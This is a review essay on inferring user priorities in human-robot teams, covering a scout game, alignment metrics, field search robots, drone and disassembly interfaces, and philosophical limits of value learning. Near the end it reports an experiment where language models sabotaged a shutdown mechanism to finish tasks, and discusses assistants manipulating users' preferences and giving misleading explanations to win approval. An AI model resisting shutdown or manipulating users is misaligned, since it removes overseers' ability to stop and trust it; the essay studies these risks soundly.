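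Sanneman and Shah (2023) later validated the tests in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports that a statistical analysis of people's results found two components, feature alignment (agreement about what matters and how much) and policy alignment (agreement about what to do). The 2021 proposal also included a total of all four scores, but a total would hide the difference between Team A and Team B. Reporting the two components separately shows a designer whether to look at the weights or at the plans that follow from them.

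### Mission success and the user's effort

Even a team that passes all four tests may not have helped the user. To measure how much the inference improved the mission, the experimenter can place the team's score between the two baselines from the first check of the map:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{team's score} - \text{score with equal weights}}{\text{score with known weights} - \text{score with equal weights}}$$

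If equal weights give 0.50, known weights give 0.70 and the scouts score 0.62, the gain is 0.6, or 60% of the improvement that perfect knowledge would have brought. A negative gain means the mission would have gone better if the scouts had ignored the user's answers.

The experimenter should report the user's effort alongside this figure, including the number of answers and the time they took. Laidlaw and colleagues report the finished share of the house, the user's actions and the assistant's contribution together, which makes it easy to see when the assistant hinders the user. One version of their PPO assistant had a contribution of −14.4% because it made more mistakes than correct moves. The simulated user finished 62.4% of the house with this assistant and 70.8% alone.

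None of these measures shows whether people would want to work with the robots. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) studied this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Researchers can measure an AI player's behaviour without involving people, but those measures correlated with people's preferences at only about 0.2 to 0.5. At best, such a measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in preferences, so a designer still has to ask people.

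## Moving from a game to supervised robots in hazardous places

Yuan and colleagues call the scout game a miniature task that "realistically mimics real-world human-machine teaming". The claim fits the game's setup much better than it fits what can go wrong in it. In the game, as at a real bomb site, only the robots enter the dangerous ground, the user communicates with them through a narrow channel, and nobody can program all the user's priorities into them beforehand.

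### A mission the scouts could not lose

The scouts always arrived and were unlikely to fail badly, so the user lost only some points when the weights were wrong and could correct the weights in the next round.

At a real bomb site, a mistake can also destroy the robot. If each route carried a 2% chance of destroying the scout that took it, the expected score of a single route would barely change, but each scout would have only a 70% chance of surviving 18 rounds, and all three would survive only 34% of the time. The scouts would also take their first risks when they knew least about the user, because they start with equal weights and do most of their learning over about the first four rounds.

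After a refusal, the game's scouts set off on a new route without asking again, which would also be dangerous in the field. The scouts in the earlier teaching example give bombs a weight of 0.60 and speed only 0.10. They rate the detour 0.48 above going straight on, and still rate it 0.22 above after one refusal, so the new route could be another detour much like the one the user refused. In the game this wastes a few moves, but a real scout could be destroyed if the user refused because the ground looked mined. Field robots need a separate "stop" command that they obey whatever they have inferred about the user's priorities.

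People may also answer differently when approving a proposal could get a robot destroyed. A cautious user might refuse every route over uncertain ground, and the scouts would treat those refusals as evidence of how much the user values speed, avoiding bombs, mapping and salvage. The game can't show how often this would happen, because its users had no reason to be cautious.

### Lost contact, wrong maps and busy operators

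In the game, every proposal reaches the user and every answer reaches the scouts, but radio contact underground is intermittent. Biggie and colleagues designed their robots to keep exploring when they lost contact. The robots returned to radio range once they had three unreported finds, or after five minutes of exploring with one find still unreported. In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, the team's supervisor spent more than three minutes trying to drive a four-legged robot down some stairs, and failed because the connection kept dropping.

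Lost messages would be a particular problem for the scouts because they share one estimate of the weights, and in the field each robot would have to keep its own copy. Suppose all three start with equal weights, the user refuses the detour, and only two of them receive the answer. Those two now rate the detour at −0.04 compared with going straight on. The third still rates it at 0.15 and sets off towards the circuit. A late answer can also mislead the robots, because it may refer to a route that a scout has already finished. Labelling each answer with its plan would let the robots tell which plan the user was answering.

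The scouts don't know what the hidden tiles contain, but they always know where they are on the board. Real robots can lose track of their position. One of Biggie and colleagues' robots slipped on a rock and fell, which threw off its position estimate and led it to add a long, winding corridor to the map that did not exist. If a supervisor refused to send a robot down that corridor because the map was wrong, scouts that only learn weights would conclude that the supervisor cared less about mapping.

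The scouts in the game also stood still until the user was done, which took about two minutes a round for people who saw full explanations. Field robots keep moving and sending reports. In Robinson and colleagues' missions, operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a robot's find when they could steer the robots, and 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not. They also rated the mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could steer.

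The game's weights stay fixed, but orders change during real missions. Ray and colleagues describe a typical search for an overdue backpacker in the mountains of Colorado, based on the first author's experience as a volunteer rescuer. Snow and high winds the day before suggest that the backpacker took shelter. Searchers have found recent campsites in two valleys, and another team is already covering one of them. Each report changes which areas are worth searching, and a request to support a team on foot could change them again.

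Training also changes what an operator's feedback means. The game's users were students who had just learned the rules, while each of Robinson and colleagues' two operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs. After watching the robots work on their own, both operators became more willing to leave them alone. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the robots took over, rolled them over and damaged the hardware. If an experienced operator stops intervening, the robots' estimate of the priorities may have improved, or the operator may have learned that intervening is risky.

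### What supervisors specify in the field

In Biggie and colleagues' mission software for the Subterranean Challenge, people give each objective a numerical weight based on its importance to the mission. Yes-or-no checks switch the objectives on and off. For each possible behaviour, the robot adds up the weights of the active objectives, and it uses these totals to choose what to do. Suppose exploring has a weight of 1 and reporting has a weight of 2. A robot explores until it has three unreported finds. The reporting objective then switches on, and the robot heads back into radio range.

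These weights serve the same purpose as the scouts' value weights, but the robots do not infer them from the supervisor's behaviour. Instead, the robots have to infer physical facts, such as where they are, which ground is unexplored and whether an object in a camera image is a backpack.

The supervisor's five interventions together took 18 minutes of the hour. Of the final 18 points, two came from driving one robot into a narrow cave corridor and six from driving another through fog. The supervisor also spotted five of the scoring objects in camera pictures after the automatic detector had missed them. The fall and a hardware failure disabled two of the four robots for about the last 20 minutes.

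To measure how much an operator adds, Robinson and colleagues ran six half-hour missions in which the operator could take control and six in which the operator could only confirm the robots' finds.

| | Operator could take control | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (square metres) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Safety-related emergency stops | 2 | 3 |

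The total of 81 appears to include two objects that the operator confirmed only after time ran out. Excluding those two, the robots found 11 fewer objects alone than with an operator, and one pair of missions accounts for seven of the 11. In that pair, an added obstacle had left only a narrow gap. The robots exploring alone got stuck and found 7 of the 16 objects, while the team with an operator found 14. In three of the other five pairs, the robots found as many objects alone as with an operator. An operator may therefore matter most in a few unusual situations, which can be hard to see in an average score.

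Again, the operators stated what mattered, and the robots bid among themselves for each task. The missions were still easier than a real emergency because the team had placed radio relays along the course in advance and a person followed each robot, ready to stop it.

Some field supervisors also accept or reject what robots offer, as the scouts' user does, but for different reasons. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a screen on which the supervisor approved or discarded objects the robots detected. A supervisor who discards a supposed backpack usually does so because it isn't one, which shows nothing about how much the supervisor cares about backpacks. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that a supervisor in the first round of the contest noticed robots sending wrong locations and types for the objects they found. Robots that learn from approvals need to distinguish factual corrections from statements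 about priorities.

Another contestant, Team CoSTAR of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave its supervisor a planning assistant called Copilot. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes how Copilot was combined with an interface inspired by video games to help one person deploy and supervise all the robots. With this kind of support, Team CoSTAR sent six robots into a course in under a minute each, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025). Copilot reduces the supervisor's workload, which is a different problem from inferring what the supervisor values.

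Jonny Kim's session from the International Space Station was part of the German Aerospace Center's Surface Avatar experiments, in which astronauts also give their commands explicitly. *MOSAIC* (2026) uses the term "scalable autonomy" for systems in which people can raise or lower each robot's level of autonomy at any time. The level affects what a robot can learn from a command. A joystick push shows where the user wants the robot to go next, and an assigned task shows what the user wants done, but neither shows how much time or risk the user would accept to achieve that goal.

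### A search map inferred from sketches and points

RINAO, a drone interface that Ray and colleagues published in March 2026, lets operators describe what interests them without drawing a flight path. The system turns their input into a map of how valuable each place is to search. A separate planner would then choose the drone's route.

Operators can give three kinds of input:

- Points on the map to visit or avoid.
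- Priorities, such as trails or an area they have drawn.
- Short directions built from menus, such as "Go west of the field", where the field is an area they have sketched.

The software divides the map into cells, which were 100 metres across in the study. For each cell, it calculates how close the nearest road, trail, structure, watercourse, body of water and tree cover are. A cell on a trail scores 1 for trails, a cell 100 metres away scores 0.37, and a cell 300 metres away scores 0.05. Each direction adds another feature, which measures how well a phrase such as "west of the field" describes the cell. The value of a cell is a weighted sum of all these features:

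$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Unlike the scouts' weights, these can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. The system starts with a weight of 0 for each feature from the geographic database, 1.5 for each feature that comes from a direction, and 6 for anything the operator marks as a priority. It then adjusts the weights to fit the operator's points, using this model of the operator:

$$P(\text{visit}) = 0.9\,s(r) + 0.1\,\big(1 - s(r)\big)$$

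Here $s$ is the logistic function, and $P(\text{visit})$ is the probability that a point the operator places in the cell is a "visit" point. Suppose trails have a weight of 2 and lakes a weight of −1. A cell on a trail, 100 metres from a lake, has a value of 2 − 0.37, or 1.63. The logistic function gives 0.84, and the probability is 0.77.

The 0.9 and 0.1 allow for mistakes. Suppose an operator accidentally marks "visit" in a cell with a value of −6. With the logistic function alone, this mark would have a probability of 0.25%, so the system would change its weights a great deal to explain it. With the allowance, the probability is about 10%, so the mistake changes the weights much less.

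Unlike the scouts, the system also tracks its uncertainty about each weight. It does this by finding the most probable set of weights and fitting a bell curve around it. Each update uses only the operator's current inputs, so an operator whose orders change can edit or delete old inputs.

### Ten experts and five measures

Ten public-safety workers tried the interface on the backpacker search, which covered about 39 square kilometres. They had a median of 13.5 years' experience and basic training, and each had also qualified as a drone pilot or taken a course in managing searches. One worker placed six points and gave one direction, while another placed 190 points and gave nine directions. A third worker revised the map 17 times.

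Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with a 2004 inverse reinforcement learning method, which looks for weights that make a planner favour the same features as an expert's drawn paths. It used the same map features and the experts' sketches and directions, but with drawn paths instead of points. Four of the five measures came from the Sanneman and Shah tests. For the fifth, experts rated 21 places from −1 (avoid) to 2 (important to visit).

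| Measure | RINAO | Inverse reinforcement learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free response | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Feature ranking | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Best demonstration | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| Preference elicitation | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Location error (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |

RINAO had the better average on every measure, but the differences in feature ranking, best demonstration and preference elicitation were not significant. With ten people, the study could easily have missed real differences. The difference in free response was significant but tiny, and both scores were poor. In preference elicitation, where experts mostly chose between two paths, RINAO's score of 0.57 was not far above chance.

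RINAO's clearest advantage was in location error, but that measure also depends on how uncertain each method was. It divides each squared error by the method's own uncertainty about that place, measured as a variance. A method that misses by one point scores 0.1 if its variance is 10 and only 0.01 if its variance is 100. RINAO could therefore have done better by making smaller errors, by being less certain, or both. Ray and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty. Publishing the unweighted errors as well would show whether RINAO's errors were actually smaller.

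The order of the sessions may also have favoured RINAO. The experts refined its map until they were satisfied, then took the tests and drew the paths for the other method. Seeing the map could have moved their answers closer to it.

On a laptop, RINAO took an average of 1.74 seconds to infer the weights, compared with 13.97 seconds for the other method, and used only 1.6% as many input points. The saving in effort is smaller than this percentage implies, because a person can draw a path of many points in one movement. Still, some experts found it hard to choose a path, because searchers adjust their route to the terrain as they go.

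Experts gave the interface an average usability score of 73 out of 100, where 68 or more is above average. One said it "lets me be more of a searcher than a pilot". The experts' confidence in using it was the lowest-rated item, and two were confused by having several ways to give the same direction.

Of the features the system lacked, experts mentioned peaks and ridges most often. This is the problem of a goal missing from the list, but the operator can partly fix it by sketching a ridge and telling the drone to go near it. This only works if the operator notices that ridges are missing, and it takes time in an area with many of them.

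Only a simulated planner used the inferred maps. It moved from cell to cell, collecting each cell's value once, so a bad map could do no physical harm. The simulation left out wind, batteries and lost contact. In one example, the planner using the inverse reinforcement learning weights entered a no-fly area to follow a trail. RINAO's planner avoided the area in that case, but RINAO treats a no-fly area as a strong preference for staying outside it, which enough value inside could in principle outweigh. A designer should build such limits into the flight planner as fixed rules that no set of weights can override.

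### Stating the goal in words

Operators can also type what they want. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), two robot arms take apart components of an electric-car battery. An operator might ask them to remove a battery cell without mentioning the screws and cables that hold it in place. The system infers the steps needed to reach the stated goal.

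The system first turns a camera image into a written list of parts and their positions. A language model then receives this list with the operator's request and writes six candidate plans. In a separate step, the same model checks the candidates and picks the first that meets all the rules, or none if they all fail. Finally, a simple program deletes any object that isn't in the original list, in case the model has invented one.

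The researchers tested the system on 600 requests across 200 real scenes and ran each request three times. A single plan from the model was fully correct 76.1% of the time. Using six candidates and both checks raised this to 82.4% but increased the average planning time from 5.6 to 32.7 seconds. The first step alone was correct 89.4% of the time. The checks cover only the text of a plan, so they can't be used to determine whether an arm can reach a part.

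Seven people with no experience controlling robots then each gave one request per arm. They reviewed the plans before pressing "Go", and all 14 matched what they wanted. This is encouraging, but a system that got 82.4% of plans right would produce 14 correct plans in a row about 7% of the time.

Participants took an average of 198 seconds to approve a correct plan and reported a low workload. One expert who entered coordinates by hand took about 300 seconds, but this figure comes from three runs, and the researchers do not treat it as a proper comparison.

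A typed sentence such as "speed first, then bombs, and ignore the gold" would give the scouts most of the ranking at once, whereas with full explanations and nearly 50 yes-or-no answers they still put about one pair of goals in four in the wrong order. But such a sentence would leave out how many minutes an inspection is worth, and the battery study did not test such trade-offs. Its operators chose which parts to remove, and the rules of disassembly largely determined the order.

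The researchers name nuclear decommissioning as a setting for future tests, though it would be much harder. Their camera system recognises five types of battery part, while a contaminated plant may contain objects nobody has listed. People may also be unable to go in and free a stuck robot arm.

### Checks before field use

Builders should start by testing with the people who will do the job, once those people have had enough practice. Most of the experts in the drone study had less than an hour with the interface, while public safety drone crews spend dozens of hours learning to use an aircraft. A useful experiment would give beginners and trained operators the same priorities in a test game. If the robots infer different weights for the two groups, those weights partly reflect experience. Operators can also label each intervention as a change of priority, a correction of the map or a rescue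 of a stuck robot, so that builders can see how often the software confuses the three.

To test a change of goal, the experimenter can change the priorities at a known moment and measure how long the robots take to adapt. Suppose the scouts have settled on 0.10 for speed and 0.60 for bombs when new orders put speed first. With the literal update and the same settings as before, the user has to refuse the detour three times before the scouts rate going straight above the detour. If the detour comes up once a round, and a round takes 1.4 minutes, that is about four minutes. If that delay is too long for the mission, the builder needs to give the user a way to announce the change directly.

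Communication is easy to degrade in simulation. The builder can delete some messages, delay others by a minute and cut off one robot for long periods. The robots should not treat a missing answer as evidence, and robots that lose contact with each other should end up with the same weights once they reconnect. Each robot also needs a rule for how far it may act on old orders.

Some test missions should include a mistake the team can't undo, such as a route that destroys a scout. The builder should count lost robots separately, because a high average score can hide them. Small trials can easily miss rare failures. If 20 independent missions pass without a loss, the true loss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 missions without a loss. Most of these would have to be simulated, with field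 trials to check that the simulated dangers are realistic.

The last check compares the inference with asking the user directly. The scout game ruled this out by design, but its users already had four sliders for showing what they thought the scouts' weights were, and they could have used these to tell the scouts the true weights in one step. In the drone study, experts ranked the features during the tests, and RINAO's ranking matched theirs with a score of only 0.43. A system that had asked for the experts' ranking and used it would have scored 1.

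A fair trial would give one group the inference system and another a short form or a typed instruction, then compare mission results, robots lost and the time users spend. It should include users who have to form their own priorities from a briefing, because priorities are unusually easy to state when users can read four percentages off a screen. If asking users works as well as inferring their priorities, the builder should start the robots with the stated priorities. The robots can then use later approvals and refusals to detect when the user's choices no longer fit those priorities, and ask whether something has changed.

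## Judging what the games show about value alignment

### Two senses of value alignment

Yuan and colleagues use "value alignment" to mean that the scouts' four weights agree with the four percentages on the user's screen. Many AI safety researchers use the term much more broadly, to mean that an AI system pursues what people want in general, including in situations nobody has encountered yet. Readers can easily confuse the two meanings because papers often leave the term undefined. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, which analysed 172 papers, found that the definitions papers did give were "diverse and often shallow".

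*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, distinguishes two kinds of value learning. A narrow system learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences no one, while an ambitious one learns the user's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow. The scouts are narrow value learners.

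A good score in a test game is evidence of narrow alignment. It counts as evidence of general alignment only if five assumptions also hold outside the game:

- The user has a stable objective.
- The user's behaviour reveals it.
- The system adopts the objective it infers.
- One user's objective is the one to serve.
- Matching that objective helps.

The scout game guarantees four of the five assumptions. The experimenter gives a single user fixed weights and scores the mission with them, and the scouts' program plans with whatever weights it has inferred. The game tests only the assumption about behaviour, so even a perfect score would not be evidence for the other four.

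### Values with no common measure

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed formal object, whether a reward function or a list of principles, can capture human values well enough for highly capable and autonomous systems. He draws partly on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the true weights that the robot in an assistance game tries to infer do not exist. The robot cannot represent this possibility, because it assumes that the user has a reward function and is uncertain only about which one.

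Another reason is that AI systems change the world their values were written for. Spizzirri's example is an assistant trained to get consent before it takes important actions. After months of friendly contact, its users approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but that approval no longer guarantees what the designers intended it to.

He thinks frequent updates don't fully answer this, because the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. The scouts, for example, revise their weights after every round, but their list of four goals never changes.

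These objections matter little for an hour-long mission. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, and the scouts fit that description well. The objections are more serious for general alignment, though Berlin's point may prove less than it seems to. A judge who cannot rank mercy against justice still has to sentence the defendant, and often does so acceptably. Without a common measure, there may be several acceptable choices instead of one best choice, and a system could still learn to pick one of them.

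In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the user in the assistance game have incomplete preferences, so that the user neither prefers one option nor considers the two equal for some pairs. They prove that a user who must choose between two such options will look partly irrational to the robot, because the user may choose differently each time. This mistaken impression can be dangerous. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off, and it has less reason to defer to someone it considers irrational.

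The scouts' yes-or-no buttons force this kind of choice. Suppose a user who cannot compare a detour with the direct route accepts the detour half the time. The logistic formula treats this as indifference. To distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, the scouts could improve the detour by 0.2 on the weighted scale. With a rationality parameter of 4, an indifferent user would now accept it 69% of the time, while a user who cannot compare the routes would still accept it about half the time. Adding a third button for "I can't compare these" would be simpler.

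Spizzirri replies that incomplete preferences only postpone the problem. When the system acts, it must still weigh the options, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and he doubts that asking can work at scale. One user can probably settle the hard cases for three scouts, but nobody could do so for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. This solution therefore works much better for the narrow sense of alignment than for the general one.

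### Robots that change what the user wants

A user's expectations and values may also keep shifting in response to what the robots do, as Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (2026), a proposal presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. They model the user's trust, expectations and comfort as hidden state in a POMDP, and the robot's actions can change that state. The robot has one reward for progress on the task and another for the user's satisfaction, so it might slow down to win back the user's trust.

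Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that a robot able to improve a user's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate it, a problem they call "influential inseparability". They argue that modelling the influence openly at least lets designers limit it, for instance by capping how fast the robot may change a user's trust.

The evidence is preliminary. Students took turns driving a Spot robot to a goal, with instructions to drive either competently or incompetently, while others watched. The observers did not know the instructions, but their ratings of competence correlated strongly with them (0.69). A robot's movements can therefore change what people think of the robot, but the study did not measure whether they change what people want.

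The scouts could influence their user without planning to. For example, their explanations might mention saved time in every round, and the user's weight on speed might rise from 0.40 to 0.60 while bombs fall from 0.30 to 0.20, mapping falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and salvage stays at 0.10. The direct route from the earlier example would then be worth 0.61 to this user instead of 0.47, so the scouts' score would rise by almost a third for the same route.

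Someone then has to decide which set of weights counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant influences her towards eating unhealthily without guilt. Alice ends up endorsing the influence, so the assistant looks aligned if judged by her final preferences. Training an assistant to satisfy people's future preferences would reward it for making those preferences easier to satisfy.

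Ananthakrishnan and colleagues offer the best reply from assistance games. Their guarantees hold when the user's goal changes between rounds, as when new orders arrive or a second survivor appears on camera, but not when it changes in response to what the players do, as Alice's does. They also prove fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance when the goals can depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

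A builder can at least measure the problem in a mission where users form their own priorities from a briefing. Users could set the sliders to match their priorities before and after the mission, and the builder could score the robots against both settings. If the robots do well only against the later settings, they may have changed the user's priorities more than they helped the user.

### Telling errors from preferences

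Research on assistance games gives some support to the assumption that behaviour reveals the objective, provided the robot has the right model of the user's errors. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, start from a weakness in earlier models of teaching, which assumed that the user simply knows what the robot believes. Their simulated user has to estimate it with a particle filter, a method that tracks many guesses at once:

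1. Begin with 100 guesses at the robot's belief.
2. After each exchange, update every guess as the robot would update its own belief.
3. When the robot acts, give more weight to the guesses that made this action likely.
4. Draw a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to these weights.

The user then chooses actions that should teach a robot with that belief. In a simulated kitchen, the robot gave the true goal a higher final probability with this method than with three rival methods. The method also earned the highest average reward in the larger kitchens, which had eight and ten recipes. In a grid where the user liked some places and disliked others, it came closest to the user's true preferences.

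Li and colleagues then varied the user's rationality parameter in the kitchen. At 0.5, the user acted so randomly that neither side settled on a stable belief. At 1, 5 and 10, the user's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. The user understood the robot better at 10 than at 5, but the robot gave the true goal a lower probability. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational users choose fewer actions that teach the robot.

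A user can therefore know exactly what the robots believe while the robots are still wrong about the user. The sliders in the scout experiment measure the user's understanding, so they cannot replace a check of the scouts' own weights. Even the fastest of these runs took far more steps than the 18 rounds of a scout game, and nobody has shown that people track a robot's belief in this way.

The simulated users made only random errors, which were less likely the worse their consequences. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that real people's errors make it hard to infer what they want, even with unlimited data. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it an open problem how this machine could work out even roughly what the person wants.

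To do better than the person, the machine has to know which of the person's choices are mistakes, and the table doesn't show this. More accurate predictions don't help, because a perfect prediction of someone's behaviour includes their errors. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair" and expects it to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

Two invented users of the scout game show how errors can hide in the data:

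| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Weight on bombs | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Weight on mapping | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Weight on salvage | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Rationality parameter | 4 | 3.2 |
| Systematic error | None | Sees every change in speed as twice its real size |

These two users are equally likely to accept any given proposal. For example, each has a 46% chance of accepting a detour that loses 0.4 on speed and gains 0.4 on bombs. User A is right to lean against the detour, which is worth −0.04 by A's weights, but user B is making a mistake, because it is worth 0.05 by B's. Scouts should therefore go straight on for A and take the detour for B, but they can't tell which user they have from any number of yes-or-no answers. If they assume that users make only random slips, they will treat B as A.

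In the scout game, the experimenter can spot the error by looking up the true weights. In the field, the scouts could tell the user how long the detour will take and see whether the answer changes. This works because B's error concerns a fact. It is much less clear what would count as correcting someone who discounts the distant future, or who cares more about one identifiable victim than about a hundred statistical ones. A wrong assumption about whether the user is teaching adds to the confusion.

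Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. A one-hour search of a bomb site is much more like the driving task than the other two.

There may be a way from narrow to general alignment that avoids this problem. According to Arbital's essay, people have some fairly clear goals that would be useful almost anywhere, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A system that learned these goals could leave the hard questions to people and help them deliberate with more time and better advice. The essay describes the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems as poorly understood.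 The scout game provides little evidence about it, because the rules fix how much control the user has and the scouts never have to learn it.

### From inferring an objective to pursuing it

The scouts act on the weights they infer because Yuan and colleagues wrote a planner that uses them. A small change to the program would produce scouts that infer the weights equally well but ignore them when planning. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, built an agent that learned its user's weights and used them to predict what the user would do, but planned with its own weights.

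A builder can read the code of a hand-written planner to see which weights it uses, but can't do the same for a system whose behaviour comes from training. Spizzirri argues that a system trained to win approval may act just like one that responds to moral reasons while conditions resemble its training, then act differently when they change. He concedes that researchers cannot always measure this difference yet. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed AssistanceZero as a way to train assistants, but tested it only on building tasks like those used in training, where the difference would be hard to see.

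There is evidence that a trained system can fail to follow a clear instruction. Benavoli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Some prompts also told the models to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more when this instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. It is not clear that better goal inference would have helped, since the models already had the instruction in writing.

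For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict order of priorities in which obeying a stop command outranks any amount of success on the task. A designer can write such a rule directly into the scouts' planner, as with a no-fly area. But they note that the rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences, which developers use to train many AI systems.

Researchers could design a game to test whether scouts adopt the user's objective as well as infer it. They would train the scouts without a hand-written planner, rewarding them for earning the user's approval, and include missions in which a misleading explanation wins approval for a worse route. They would then ask the scouts to predict the user's choices between fully described routes. Scouts that predict these choices correctly but still give the misleading explanation have inferred the user's objective without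 adopting it.

### Several users with different aims

A real bomb site may have a commander who wants to move quickly and a disposal officer who wants every circuit inspected. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to one robot and several people, each with a private reward. The robot tries to maximise some combination of these rewards, so someone first has to choose how to combine them.

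Suppose one plan is worth 0.9 to the commander and 0.1 to the officer, and another is worth 0.45 to each. The first plan is better if the robots maximise the total reward (1.0 against 0.9), but the second is better if they maximise the reward of the less satisfied person (0.45 against 0.1). Even a perfect estimate of both people's priorities would not settle which rule the robots should use.

The people also no longer share the robot's reward, which gives them a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose the officer's true weight on bombs is 0.5, the commander's is 0.1, and the robots use the average, which is 0.3 if both are honest. The officer can do better by acting as if their weight were 0.9, since averaging that with the commander's 0.1 gives the 0.5 the officer wants. If the commander responds by acting as if their weight were 0, the officer can go up to 1. The average is again 0.5,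 but the robots have now seen two extreme preferences that neither person holds.

Fickinger and colleagues show that people can exploit a common form of inverse reinforcement learning in the same way, and that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration. Their explanation rests on Allan Gibbard's theorem that a procedure for group decisions will sometimes reward people for misrepresenting their preferences, unless it leaves only two possible outcomes or puts one person in charge. A more general version of the theorem also covers procedures that involve chance.

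Exaggeration helps people mainly when their aims conflict. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, simulated two people who each showed a robot a path around a small grid. The second person cared about two features of the ground. That person did best with an honest path when the first person wanted one of those features, but did better with a misleading path when the first wanted only a third feature.

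The December 2020 paper's remedy is to make the demonstrations real work with real results, so that a person who demonstrates the wrong thing loses some of their own reward. Suppose rewards are whole numbers up to $M$, and people care $\beta$ times as much about the results of their own work as about what the robot does later. (This $\beta$ is not the rationality parameter.) By giving a misleading demonstration, a person loses at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$, so honesty is always best when $\beta$ is greater than $M$.

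People also have less reason to vote dishonestly when they care about the direct result of their own vote as well as the group's decision. With three voters, three options and a simple vote, a third of the possible preferences give someone a reason to vote dishonestly if only the group's decision matters to them. The share falls to a ninth when both matter equally to each voter.

The scouts' users do have a stake in their answers, because the scouts follow any route the user accepts. But the stake is small at the start of a mission. An officer who refuses a detour worth 0.12 loses that amount once, while the refusal changes the scouts' weights and can affect the next 17 rounds. The remedy also limits how useful the robots can be, since it works best when people earn much of the reward through their own work.

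Pragmatic reading, in which the scouts treat every surprising refusal as a lesson, could make matters worse when users disagree, because it would reward them for exaggerating. A lone user who refuses a good detour to correct the scouts helps the whole team, but an officer who clicks the same button in a dispute with the commander takes more than a fair share of influence.

### When matching the user's priorities helps

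In the scout game, matching the user's weights is good by definition because the experimenter uses those weights to score the mission. Bhat and Shi's experiments remove that guarantee, since the user and the robot each have their own priorities and nobody supplies a true reward.

The participants, 54 students at the University of Michigan, played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a software agent recommended going in with or without an armoured robot. Waiting for the robot took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points. The participant made the final decision, then rated their trust in the agent.

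Every participant played three missions in a balanced order, each with a different agent:

- The non-learner assumed that the user's weights on health and time were the same as its own.
- The non-adaptive learner inferred the user's weights but kept planning with its own.
- The adaptive learner inferred the user's weights and planned with them.

The learners' model of the user included trust. A user with trust $t$ follows a recommendation with probability $t + (1-t)q$, where $q$ is the probability that the user would have chosen that action anyway. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 for a cautious user and 0.2 for a hurried one. Without trust, the cautious user is four times as likely to follow the advice. With trust at 0.8, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.84, so following the advice is hardly any evidence about the user's priorities. The hurried user is still four times as likely to ignore the advice at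 any level of trust below 1. The scouts' update leaves out trust, so users who accept plans because they trust the scouts could mislead it.

In the first experiment, 30 people worked with agents that started from a good estimate of typical weights, based on earlier participants. In the second, 24 people worked with agents that started with no information.

| | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
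|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Willingness to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting information** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
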